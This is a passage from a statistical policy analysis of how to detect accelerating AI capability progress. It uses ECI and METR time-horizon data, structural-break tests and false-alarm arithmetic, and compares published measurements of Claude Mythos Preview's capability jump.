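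A baseline of 2024 alone is no more stable on this scale. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's original measurements, the leading model on 1 January 2024 was a version of GPT-4 from the previous November, with a horizon of 8.6 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 39 minutes in December, which implies a doubling time of 160 days. Claude 3 Opus set a record on the ECI but not on METR's tasks, where its horizon was only 6.4 minutes. An auditor who started with that model would get a doubling time of 112 days. Five times faster would then mean doubling every 22 days instead of every 32.

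### Long and short periods

The usual remedy for unstable endpoints is a longer period, and it works well against random error. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of a fitted slope is

σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the date of each model and t̄ is the average date. Models far from the average date do most to reduce the error. Suppose σ is one point and a new record comes every two months. A one-year baseline has seven records and a standard error of 1.1 points a year. A three-year baseline has 19 records and a standard error of 0.25. At a true rate of 14 points a year, these are errors of 8% and 2%.

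The formula assumes that the slope stayed the same throughout the baseline period. If a three-year baseline covers two years at 8.3 points a year and one at 15.5, the average is 10.7, which doesn't match the pace in either part. A threshold of twice the baseline rate would be 21.4 points a year, compared with 16.7 if the baseline covered only the slow years and 31 if it covered only the fast one. The small standard error would be misleading, because it measures how precisely the auditor has estimated the average, not whether progress held steady at that rate.

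A short recent baseline avoids this mixture but treats any acceleration within it as normal. It can also be too short to show a change. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's April 2026 study, based on coding tasks with five attempts and no external tools, showed no acceleration. This may be because developers had not focused their training on such tasks, or because the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to establish an earlier pace with confidence.

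Starting the baseline earlier also introduces errors, because researchers tested old models on fewer benchmarks. To extend the ECI before 2023, Epoch AI had to accept some models with only three benchmark results instead of the usual four. Even the record-setting models, which all had at least four results, have uncertain scores. Megatron-Turing NLG set a record in January 2022, but its 90% interval runs from 94 to 127 points, wider than the rise from GPT-4 to o1. Epoch began the series in December 2021 because it had only two usable models from 2019 and 2020. The index therefore cannot supply a baseline for 2018–2024, the longer of the two periods that Anterola and colleagues suggest for their harmonized rule. METR's series is a better candidate, but it also starts too late, in 2019.

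Anterola and colleagues expect the longer period to give a more precise trend and 2024 alone to give a somewhat higher one. In their worked example, they use the slope between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's version of the index, which is 16.4 points a year. This matches neither period, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025.

Including that last model raises the slope considerably. On the public index, the slope between the same two models is 15.5 points a year. If the auditor stops at the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the end of 2024, the slope is 12.0. Starting from Claude 2 in July 2023 lowers that only slightly, to 11.5. The fivefold threshold would be 60 points a year if the baseline ends in 2024 and 77 if it runs into February 2025. Anterola and colleagues call their rule a floor for the industry, so they should explain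 a choice that raises the threshold by more than a quarter.

The newest model in a comparison affects the result as much as the last model in the baseline does. METR and Anthropic both used Anthropic's version of the ECI to estimate progress at the company. According to the website Globaia, METR's November 2026 estimate is higher than the one in Anthropic's system card mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

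Frequent releases can also distort a fitted slope by giving some months more weight. Epoch AI therefore also fitted its curves to a daily series, interpolated linearly between successive records, and its main conclusions held. An auditor can easily do the same, but the interpolated values are not new measurements, and treating them as independent would make the slope look far more certain than it is.

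Choosing a period entirely on one side of a break also assumes that there is a break. Ho and colleagues caution that real accelerations might be more continuous. If the pace had risen gradually from 2022 to 2026, every end date would give a different normal rate, and no date would be clearly right.

### Revisions to past data

Even with fixed dates, the baseline can change when researchers revise the scores. METR's original measurements gave GPT-4 a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 one of 137 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 187 days. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which used a larger set of tasks, lowered GPT-4's horizon to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's to 214 minutes. This shortened the doubling time to 148 days, making measured progress 27% faster even though neither model had changed.

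In March 2026 METR made a further correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about 29 days of progress. The correction changes the slope more when the period is shorter. Suppose it lowers only the newest model's horizon, by 20%, and the baseline doubling time stays at 196 days. Over two years, the recent doubling time rises from 89 to 93 days and the slope ratio falls from 2.2 to 2.1. Over six months, the doubling time rises to 106 days and the ratio falls to 1.9, so the correction alone would reverse a finding that the rate of progress had doubled.

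Epoch AI re-estimates every ECI score when it adds models or benchmarks. The gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 is 11.0 points (13.1 a year) in the mid-2026 edition and 12.5 points (14.9 a year) in the September edition. The slope from Claude 3 Opus to o1 changes less between editions, from 19.6 points a year in the December 2025 edition to 20.2 in the September edition.

Correcting a model's date can matter more than correcting its score. The December 2025 table lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.32 and a date of 24 May 2024. The September 2026 table splits it into a May version, which scores 127.17, and a September version, which scores 132.69. The older table therefore shows the record rising at 16.5 points a year between 1 January and late May 2024, while the newer one shows it rising at 8.1 points a year until Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release in June.

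Epoch AI found its April 2024 break using data with the earlier date. Moving 5 points of progress from May to September could well shift the break closer to the release of the first reasoning models. It would also change what a baseline "before the break" contains.

A change of scale can also look like acceleration. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, and that Epoch plans to keep roughly to these scores as it adds benchmarks. While the scores are fixed, the slope between the two models stays at 17.7 points a year. If new benchmarks show that the real gap between them was larger than Epoch had thought, their scores don't change and all the other gaps on the scale shrink.

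Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports being told that Anthropic had set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 instead of the original version. The October version scores 134.3 on the public index. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the 15.7-point gap between the two models on the public index would become 20 points on Anthropic's scale, and every slope would be 27% steeper. This would not affect a ratio calculated entirely on Anthropic's scale, but an auditor who divided a rate on that scale by a public baseline would get a ratio of 2 instead of 1.6.

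### Freezing the dates and the data

A rule that uses "the 2024 rate" or "historical rates" leaves all these choices to whoever applies it, who usually knows the new model's score by then. A company could pick whichever start date, index version or definition of a release keeps it below the threshold, and defend each choice as reasonable. A regulator who wanted to stop the company could pick the ones that put it above the threshold. To prevent this, the rule should specify the first and last dates of the baseline, the models it includes, the kind of date that counts and the version of the data.

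Freezing the edition would keep errors, such as the wrong date for Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the baseline even after they were known. The freeze also cannot last indefinitely, because strong new models need new benchmarks, and their scores will come from later editions that are not comparable with the frozen one. Dividing new rates by the old figure of 8.3 points a year would repeat the mistake of mixing two scales.

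The rule can handle this by fixing the method for calculating the baseline as well as the baseline itself. An auditor who has to adopt a new edition would use it to recalculate the baseline from the same models and dates, and to calculate the current rate. Where the old edition still covers the models, the auditor would publish the ratio under both editions. The change would take effect on a date announced in advance. If it moved a company across the threshold, the auditor would have to explain which revised scores were responsible before the company gained or lost any duties. Whether to extend the baseline to include later years of progress should be decided separately from the adoption of a new edition.

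Publishing how much the ratio depends on the baseline's endpoints would be just as useful. The auditor could recalculate the ratio after dropping the first model in the baseline, and again after dropping the last. For 2024, starting with Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4's standing record raises the baseline from 17.1 to 20.2 points a year, or 18%. With a threshold multiple of two, a company would need a ratio of about 2.4 on the lower baseline to exceed the threshold with either starting model.

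## Detecting a trend break from a handful of models

Once a rule has fixed its dates and data, an auditor can calculate a slope ratio to two decimal places, but a ratio above one does not prove that the pace has changed. Scores scatter around any trend, partly because benchmarks are imperfect and partly because some models are better than others from the same month. The industry frontier provides only about seven new records a year, so it is difficult for a break test to rule out this scatter as the explanation.

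### Fitting two connected lines

Ho and colleagues look for accelerations with a two-piece linear fit. They keep mainly the record-setting models, since the question is how fast the frontier is moving. This choice favours lucky scores, because a model whose measured score is slightly too high is more likely to count as a record. They then fit two lines that meet at a break date τ:

C(t) = a + b·t up to τ

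C(t) = a + b·τ + c·(t − τ) after τ

Here b is the slope before the break and c is the slope after it. For a given break date τ, a computer finds the values of a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the models' scores and the line. An auditor who knows the break date in advance needs only one fit. Otherwise the computer tries many dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum. Ho and colleagues count an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio c/b exceeds a threshold such as 2.

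The procedure can find a break where there is none. Suppose eight record-setting models come out two months apart and score 141, 142, 143, 145, 149, 150, 151 and 155. These invented scores come from a straight line that starts at 140 and rises one point a month, with −1, 0 or +1 added to each point. The table shows the two-piece fit for a break at each release date between the first and last models.

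| Break at month | Slope before, points per year | Slope after, points per year | Slope ratio | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 12.9 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 2.05 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 11.1 | 13.4 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 11.1 | 21.4 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

Placing the break at month 4 gives the smallest error and a slope ratio of 2.05. Anyone using a threshold of 2 would conclude that the pace of progress had doubled, although the underlying pace never changed. The ratios are largest near the ends of the series, where one of the two lines is fitted to very few models.

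The dates of real breaks are uncertain too. When Ho and colleagues added data from before 2023, the acceleration they had dated to April 2024 moved to the middle of the year and shrank from 1.95 to about 1.7. For METR's time horizons, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* cites a fit in which the faster trend began around February or March 2024, whereas Epoch AI put the change in October. The date matters for explaining the break because OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, came out in September. If the faster trend began in the spring, reasoning models can't have started it, and the post notes that several non-reasoning models are also on the faster trend.

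### Tests on simulated progress

Ho and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated data, where they knew whether and when progress had accelerated. In the example settings in their appendix, 600 models come out at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises linearly until the start of 2027 and then at a multiple of that pace, while 30 benchmarks become steadily harder throughout. Individual models vary randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.05 capability units, or about 1.2 points on the ECI, judging by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the two scales.

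Each simulated model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%. Using only the remaining scores, the detector first estimates every model's capability with the equation behind the ECI, then looks for a break among the frontier models.

The study varied the size of the acceleration (2, 4 or 8 times), the noise (from half to four times a baseline level) and the share of models that accelerated (25% or 100%). With baseline noise and every model accelerating, the procedure detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise had by far the largest effect, and detection took 4.1 times as long on average at the highest level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, with a fourfold acceleration detected only slightly sooner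 than a twofold or eightfold one.

When run on simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure still reported one in 38% of cases on average. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

This false-alarm rate makes the quick detections less impressive, because a procedure that often reports an acceleration when there is none will also report some real ones early by luck. That might help explain why larger accelerations were hardly easier to detect. The example settings also favor detection, with 60 models a year and seven years of steady progress before the break, whereas the real ECI has good data only from 2023. The appendix lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times and a scenario in which 10% of models speed up. None of these match the main text, so it is unclear which settings produced the headline results.

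Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations, which then need to be checked against other evidence. It would be a poor basis for stopping development because many of its alarms could be false. Suppose an auditor carries out 1,000 reviews, 100 of them during a real doubling, and the method detects 90 of those. At a false-alarm rate of 38%, the other 900 reviews would produce 342 false alarms, so only 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21%, would be real. That share would be 42% at the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations and 16% at the highest.

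The chance of at least one false alarm rises with the number of developers tested. If an auditor applied the procedure to five developers whose progress was perfectly steady, and their errors were independent, that chance would be 91% (1 − 0.62⁵).

### Statistical tests for a break

Economists have studied this problem for decades, because they need to know whether a policy or a crisis has changed a trend. The oldest standard tool is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow introduced in 1960 for a break at a known date. It compares how well the data fit with and without the break:

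F = [(S₁ − S₂) / q] / [S₂ / (n − p)]

S₁ is the total squared error of a single line, and S₂ is that of the fit with a break. There are n models, the fit with a break has p parameters, and the break adds q of those parameters. Chow's version allows two unconnected lines, so q is 2. If the lines must connect, q is 1.

In the invented series, the best break reduces the squared error from 6.0 to 3.7, so F = 2.3 / (3.7/5), or about 3.1. With so few models, scatter alone would produce an F above 6.6 in only one series out of 20, so an auditor testing at the 5% level would need an F above 6.6 to reject a single straight line. The auditor therefore avoids the false alarm, even though the slope ratio is above 2.

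The 6.6 applies only if the auditor chose month 4 before seeing the scores. A search picks the date at which the scatter happens to look most like a break, so the largest F will often be high by chance. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives the critical values that such a search requires. For one changing parameter in a large sample, the 5% critical value is 3.79 at a single fixed date. It rises to 8.68 if the search covers everything except the first and last 15% of the data. For two parameters, as in Chow's version, it rises from 5.97 to 11.72. (With two parameters, the statistic to compare with these values is 2F, not F.)

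A statistic of 6 would therefore be significant if the auditor had named the date in advance, but not if the auditor had found it by searching. Small errors in these critical values matter. Andrews published the table to correct one from 1993, in which the values for eight parameters were so low that a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate of 8.4%.

Andrews's critical values come from simulations of very long series, and the theory behind them doesn't strictly cover a trend over time. An auditor with eight models should calculate critical values directly, by simulating thousands of straight-line series with the same release dates and noise, running the full search on each, and finding the value that only 5% of the results exceed. The auditor could use the same simulations to find the slope ratio that Ho and colleagues' procedure needs for a tolerable false-alarm rate.

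*TasteVal* (2026) shows how much searching for the break date adds to the uncertainty. It studies how well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running, and expresses their performance as a compute multiplier. It calculated F at every release date with at least three models on each side and placed the break where F was largest, on 11 December 2025. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and has doubled every three months since. The 95% confidence interval for the newer doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months if the break date is treated as known, but 1.7 to 5.0 months if the search is repeated for each resampled set of data.

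A series may also have more than one break. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed methods for estimating the unknown dates of several breaks and testing how many there are. These methods would suit a frontier that sped up when reasoning models arrived and might speed up again through automated research. But fitting three separate trends requires at least twice as many models as fitting one, and each segment of the series might contain only a handful.

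One of the candidate curves in Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration includes a break only if the break improves the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each extra parameter to a measure of the errors. For the invented series, a break lowers the error measure by 8 × ln(6.0/3.7), or 3.9, but adds a penalty of 2 × ln 8, or 4.2, for its date and new slope. The criterion therefore narrowly favors the straight line.

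Epoch AI then compared how well its curves predicted models they had not been fitted to, which guards against choosing a curve that fits the past well but forecasts badly. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, forecast later ones, then added one model and repeated the process. The main measure was the average error up to six months ahead. To see whether the winning curve depended on a few models, Epoch AI dropped individual observations and checked whether a different curve came first. It describes this stability check as approximate, not a formal test.

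### How far a ninth model must stand out

A regulator watching for acceleration usually cares most about the newest model. The best-fitting line through the invented series rises one point a month and forecasts a score of 156 for a ninth model at month 16. The scatter around the line, s, is one point, an illustrative noise level. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals imply a measurement error of about 0.9 points for o1 and 2.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, and real differences between models would add to the scatter.

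The 95% prediction interval is

forecast ± t* × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where t₀ is the new model's release date, t̄ is the average date of the earlier models, and t* is 2.45 for a line fitted to eight models. The three terms under the root allow for scatter in the new score, uncertainty in the height of the line and uncertainty in its slope. Here they are 1, 0.125 and 0.48. The margin is 2.45 × 1 × √1.61, or 3.1 points, so the interval runs from 152.9 to 159.1.

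The ninth model would have to score more than 159.1 to stand out from the trend. That is 4.1 points above its predecessor, about twice the usual gain between releases. If the pace doubled at month 14, the ninth model's expected score would be only 158. The next table follows that doubling through four models and shows the margin for two levels of scatter.

| Model | Month | Forecast on the old trend | Expected score after doubling | Gap | Margin, s = 1 | Margin, s = 2 |
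|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | 16 | 156 | 158 | 2 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Tenth | 18 | 158 | 162 | 4 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Eleventh | 20 | 160 | 166 | 6 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Twelfth | 22 | 162 | 170 | 8 | 3.8 | 7.7 |

With one point of scatter, the expected gap first exceeds the margin at the tenth model, four months after the change. With two points, it doesn't exceed the margin until the twelfth model, eight months after the change. A fivefold acceleration would be obvious much sooner, because the ninth model's expected score would be 164.

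These margins assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. Ho and colleagues ran four tests of this assumption on their own capability scores, and three rejected it while one did not. If extreme errors are more common than the formula assumes, a model could exceed the margin by chance more than one time in 40.

A high threshold multiple can partly substitute for a break test. Anterola and colleagues calculate a rate from just two models and make no allowance for noise. But at a baseline of 12 points a year, their fivefold rule requires a gain of 15 points in three months instead of the usual three. If each score has an error of two points, the gain has an error of 2.8 points (2 × √2), so noise would have to add 12 points, more than four times its typical amount, to trigger the rule. A twofold threshold over the same three months is much more vulnerable to noise, because it requires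 only three extra points, which noise would add about one time in seven. Over a full year, the twofold threshold requires 12 extra points and is as safe from noise as the fivefold rule is over three months.

### Testing after every release

A false alarm becomes more likely if the auditor repeats the test with every new record. When the trend hasn't changed, each model has a 2.5% chance of landing above its 95% prediction interval. With seven independent tests a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 16%. To keep that yearly chance at 2.5%, the auditor would need a limit that each model has only a 0.36% chance of exceeding. For the ninth model in the example, this raises the margin from 3.1 points to 5.1.

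No fixed limit of this kind, however strict, can prevent false alarms indefinitely. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that an ordinary break test, repeated each time new data arrive, will eventually report a nonexistent break with probability one. They propose two monitoring procedures that limit the total chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues.

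One method builds on the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which Brown, Durbin and Evans introduced in 1975 for data that were already complete. For each new model, the auditor divides the forecast error by its standard error, adds the result to a running total, and reports a break if the total crosses a boundary. Four models that each score one standard error above the forecast would all pass individually, but their total is 4. If the trend has not changed, the total after four models has a standard deviation of only 2. A CUSUM can therefore detect a modest acceleration even when no single model stands out.

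The other procedure, fluctuation monitoring, re-estimates the slope as data arrive and compares it with the slope from the baseline period. In both procedures the boundary moves outward over time, which controls false alarms in the long run. In simulations, Chu and colleagues found that the time to detection depends on the size of the change, the signal-to-noise ratio and the date of the break. The rule has to specify the boundary from the start, along with the baseline's dates.

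Both procedures control false alarms in large samples, but a baseline of eight models is small. The auditor would therefore need to simulate series of the right length, as with Andrews's critical values. The methods also treat each new score as new information. If Epoch AI revises all its scores together, the past errors change and the auditor has to recalculate the whole running total.

### When the newest model is the outlier

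Suppose the ninth model scores 162, six points above its forecast and well outside the interval. To estimate the new pace from this one score, the auditor has to assume when the new trend began. If it began at month 14, when the old line stood at 154, the estimated pace is four points a month, four times the old one, with a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 5.5. If it began at month 15, the same score implies seven points a month.

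Most break tests avoid this situation by excluding breaks near either end of the data. For example, a search through 20 records that excludes 15% at each end cannot place a break within the last three. *TasteVal* requires three models on each side of a break, which has a similar effect. A new frontier record usually appears every seven weeks, so three models take about five months to appear.

The newest model's score is also likely to be the least certain, because the strongest model is closest to the top of existing benchmarks. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an error of one percentage point near a score of 50% changes the capability estimate by 0.04 units. Near 95%, the same error changes it by 0.21 units. At Ho and colleagues' average frontier pace, the first change equals about one month of progress and the second about four and a half months.

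A benchmark can hardly separate the leading models once they all score near the maximum. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) measures a benchmark's ability to separate models by the standard deviation of scores among models from the same period, and treats that ability as lost when scores exceed 90%. An index can add harder benchmarks, but at first few models have scores on them. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was less than two months old and had a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. By September 2026, o1 had been out for almost two years, and its interval in Epoch AI's later edition was less than half as wide, from 140.9 to 143.7.

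A developer can also raise a score by training specifically for popular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks that the major companies report with estimates from benchmarks they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, or roughly three ECI points. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is about as large as the margin for the ninth model.

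Even if the score of 162 is accurate, it could be a one-time jump in level or the start of a steeper slope. The forecast for the tenth model, at month 18, is 158 if the ninth was a fluke, 164 if progress jumped once and then resumed its old pace, and 170 if it continued at four points a month. These forecasts are far enough apart for the tenth model's score to help distinguish them. If the ninth model had instead scored 158, as expected if the pace had doubled, the three forecasts would be 158, 160 and 162, and a tenth model that scored 160 would be compatible with all of them.

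In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that Claude Mythos was a single step and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. thezvi argues that this view became untenable once METR included later unreleased models, which gave it more data points after the possible break without a wait for public releases.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a false alarm

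Each additional model makes a break easier to confirm, but capability keeps rising while the auditor waits. Two more records take about 14 weeks to arrive. In that time the frontier gains 3.8 ECI points at its usual pace of 14 points a year, 7.5 points at twice that pace and 19 at five times. The gain would be larger under runaway progress.

The delay can matter even when an auditor has access to a company's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. It published the review in November, almost four months after that date, and still went no further than calling it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

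A false alarm costs the company time, revenue and possibly its lead over competitors. It also costs the rule some of its authority, since a company that has paused once because of a flattering set of benchmarks will be less willing to pause again. How much evidence to demand depends on the ratio of these costs. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, stopping is worthwhile when

p × cost of missing a real acceleration > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

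With the 21% from the earlier example, pausing is justified only if missing a real acceleration would be at least 3.8 times as bad as pausing unnecessarily. Someone who expects runaway progress to be catastrophic would readily accept that ratio. But this argument is weaker than it seems, because if it justified stopping on a 21% alarm, it would also justify many other precautions that don't depend on the alarm.

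A rule can reduce the conflict by attaching different duties to different amounts of evidence. If a single model scored above its prediction interval, the rule could require the developer to allow further tests and show the auditor its internal models. Running the benchmark tests four times independently would halve the random measurement error within days or weeks, although it couldn't show whether the model was an exceptional one-off. The rule could then require a pause only if a second model scored above the old trend or a CUSUM crossed its boundary. Two successive models would both score above their 95% intervals by chance only about once in 1,600 pairs if their errors were independent. False alarms would be more common if the same baseline error or the same overgenerous benchmark raised both scores.

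More models and repeated tests reduce random error, but not the uncertainty from the choice of method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's slope ratio had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods. That range runs from almost no acceleration to well past Anthropic's threshold of two. The rule therefore also has to fix the method of analysis in advance.

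## Claude Mythos Preview and its successors measured by each definition

Published estimates for Claude Mythos Preview range from an ordinary point on the industry's trend to a more than fourfold acceleration, depending on the method. Anthropic gave selected partners access to the model on 7 April 2026 and published its own measurement of the jump, which outsiders then recalculated in several ways. In the system card, Anthropic placed the model above its previous trend but denied that AI-accelerated research was the reason.

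### How Anthropic measured the jump

Anthropic's earlier system cards relied on a set of automated research tasks. A model that failed them was unlikely to speed up AI research much. Mythos Preview and its immediate predecessors passed nearly all of them, so the results gave little assurance about these models. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic began to measure the capability trend using the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of Epoch AI's index.

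The AECI uses the same equation as the public index. Its data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. A single fit puts all the models and benchmarks on one scale. But few models have scores on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the link between the two sets of data is weak, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ones.

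The fit treats each configuration of a model, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, as a separate model. For the trend, Anthropic keeps only the best configuration of each Claude model and drops any model that did not beat the earlier ones. It then fits two straight lines, much as Ho and colleagues did. It tries a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview instead of searching for the best break date.

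If the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.6, the trend rises 15.7 points a year before it and 67.4 after it, a slope ratio of 4.3. Placing the break one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, gives slopes of 15.5 and 28.8 and a ratio of 1.86. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the system card, gives a ratio of about 2.0 for a break at Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The ratio is highest for the latest break because Mythos Preview is the only model on the steeper line, so any error in its score directly changes the slope. Moving the break back to Opus 4.5 adds Opus 4.6 to the later line and cuts the slope by more than half. The ratio would meet a rule requiring a doubling at one of these breaks, just miss it at another, and be too close to call at Sonnet 4.5.

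### How Anthropic checked the result

Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio depended on them. It also ran a walk-forward test, which checks whether every new model looks like a break on the day it comes out. For each past release date, it re-estimated all the scores using only the data available at the time. This test is sensible because the method has a high risk of false alarms.

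Anthropic doesn't report the ratios from either check. It describes the slope ratio as relatively stable when data are removed, but later concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and the method. Without the figures, outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate, or how many earlier Claude models would have looked like breaks.

The score is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks in the data are too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them help to locate it on the scale. Anthropic estimated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and called those for Mythos Preview "quite large". The error bars show how much the score depends on which of Anthropic's chosen benchmarks are in the fit, but not how much it would change with benchmarks outside that set. Anthropic names benchmark selection as its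 greatest uncertainty.

### The same jump by other methods

Anterola and colleagues applied their harmonized rule to scores they read off Anthropic's graph: 145 for Opus 4.5, 152 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 was only 61 days old, too recent for a rule with a three-month minimum, so they measured from Opus 4.5:

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

The baseline is 16.4 points a year, which gives a ratio of 2.66. Measured from Opus 4.6 alone, the rate is 53.9 points a year and the ratio is 3.29. Both ratios are well below the required five. To reach five over 134 days, Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175, so small errors in reading the graph don't change the result.

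These rates differ from Anthropic's even when both start from the same model. From Opus 4.5, Anterola and colleagues get 43.6 points a year and Anthropic gets 28.8. From Opus 4.6, they get 53.9 and Anthropic gets 67.4. A likely reason is that Anterola and colleagues connect the scores of two models, while Anthropic's later line starts from the height of the fitted trend. If Opus 4.5 scored below the trend and Opus 4.6 above it, Anthropic's rate would be lower from Opus 4.5 and higher from Opus 4.6, as it is here.

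Nine days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used a third method. It fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, a lead of about five months (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). The normal rate in the earlier card was 15.7 points a year, although both cards describe progress up to Opus 4.6. Anthropic re-estimates every score when it adds data, which may explain the difference.

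Mythos Preview's five-month lead has a wide margin of error. Anthropic later gave a 95% interval of about plus or minus four points for the next Mythos model's score. If Mythos Preview's score were off by that much, its lead could be anywhere from under two months to almost nine.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis published on Substack, takes its title from the highest of Anthropic's ratios. Two months at 4.28 times the old pace equal about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. Its author also read the scores off the graph and found a gain of only about 8 points since Opus 4.6, equal to six months of progress at the old pace. The author suspected a misreading, but the same difference between a model's score and the height of the trend could explain the mismatch.

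The analysis then converts the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, starting from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Todd estimated around 40 hours from the past correlation between METR's results and the AECI. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, so its tests could not show which estimate was better. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also explores what would happen if the faster pace continued, but considers Mythos Preview more likely to be an outlier.

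### Mythos Preview on the industry's trend

According to Todd, outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the public industry trend, with a score of about 161. Epoch AI had not yet published an official score. As a reader of Todd's article pointed out, the estimates convert Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, so they are not a second measurement of the model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* attributes one conversion to the technology writer Ramez Naam, who reportedly made it with help from Claude Opus. That conversion's score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one.

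A rough check supports the general conclusion. In Epoch AI's September edition, GPT-5.4 Pro held the record from early March with 158.55. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 159.8 by 7 April. A score of 161 is 1.2 points above that, or about one month ahead. The true figure was probably slightly lower because of the error in Anthropic's scale that Todd reports. By July, Anthropic was using the original June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its anchor.

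The model can be far above Anthropic's trend and close to the industry's because Anthropic started behind. Todd lists catching up as one possible explanation for the jump. The two indexes may also weight skills differently. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while the top of the public index depends more on mathematics. Coding skills matter more than mathematics for automated AI research, so there is some reason to base a rule aimed at that risk on Anthropic's index, despite its private benchmarks.

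### A larger lead in cybersecurity

A general index can hide a jump in one field, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

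Some early comparisons found little difference between the two models. Epoch AI attributes this partly to some testers using a weaker, early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks that both models had nearly solved. Newer, harder tests showed the gap. An auditor who used the early checkpoint would have measured a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners received.

The evidence is strongest for exploit development, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It is weaker for finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for its partners' searches, and more searching finds more flaws even with an unchanged model. In curl, a heavily tested piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found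 one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives.

### The results side by side

The last column of this table gives every result in months of excess progress. For example, six months of progress in two months is an excess of four months.

| Measurement | What counts as normal | Result | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, break at Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year, ratio 4.3 | 7 months |
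| Anthropic, break at Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year, ratio 1.86 | 4 months |
| Anthropic, break at Sonnet 4.5 | Slope before Sonnet 4.5 | Ratio about 2.0 | 6 months |
| Anterola and colleagues, from Opus 4.5 | 16.4 points a year | 43.6 points a year, ratio 2.66 | 7 months |
| Anterola and colleagues, from Opus 4.6 | 16.4 points a year | 53.9 points a year, ratio 3.29 | 5 months |
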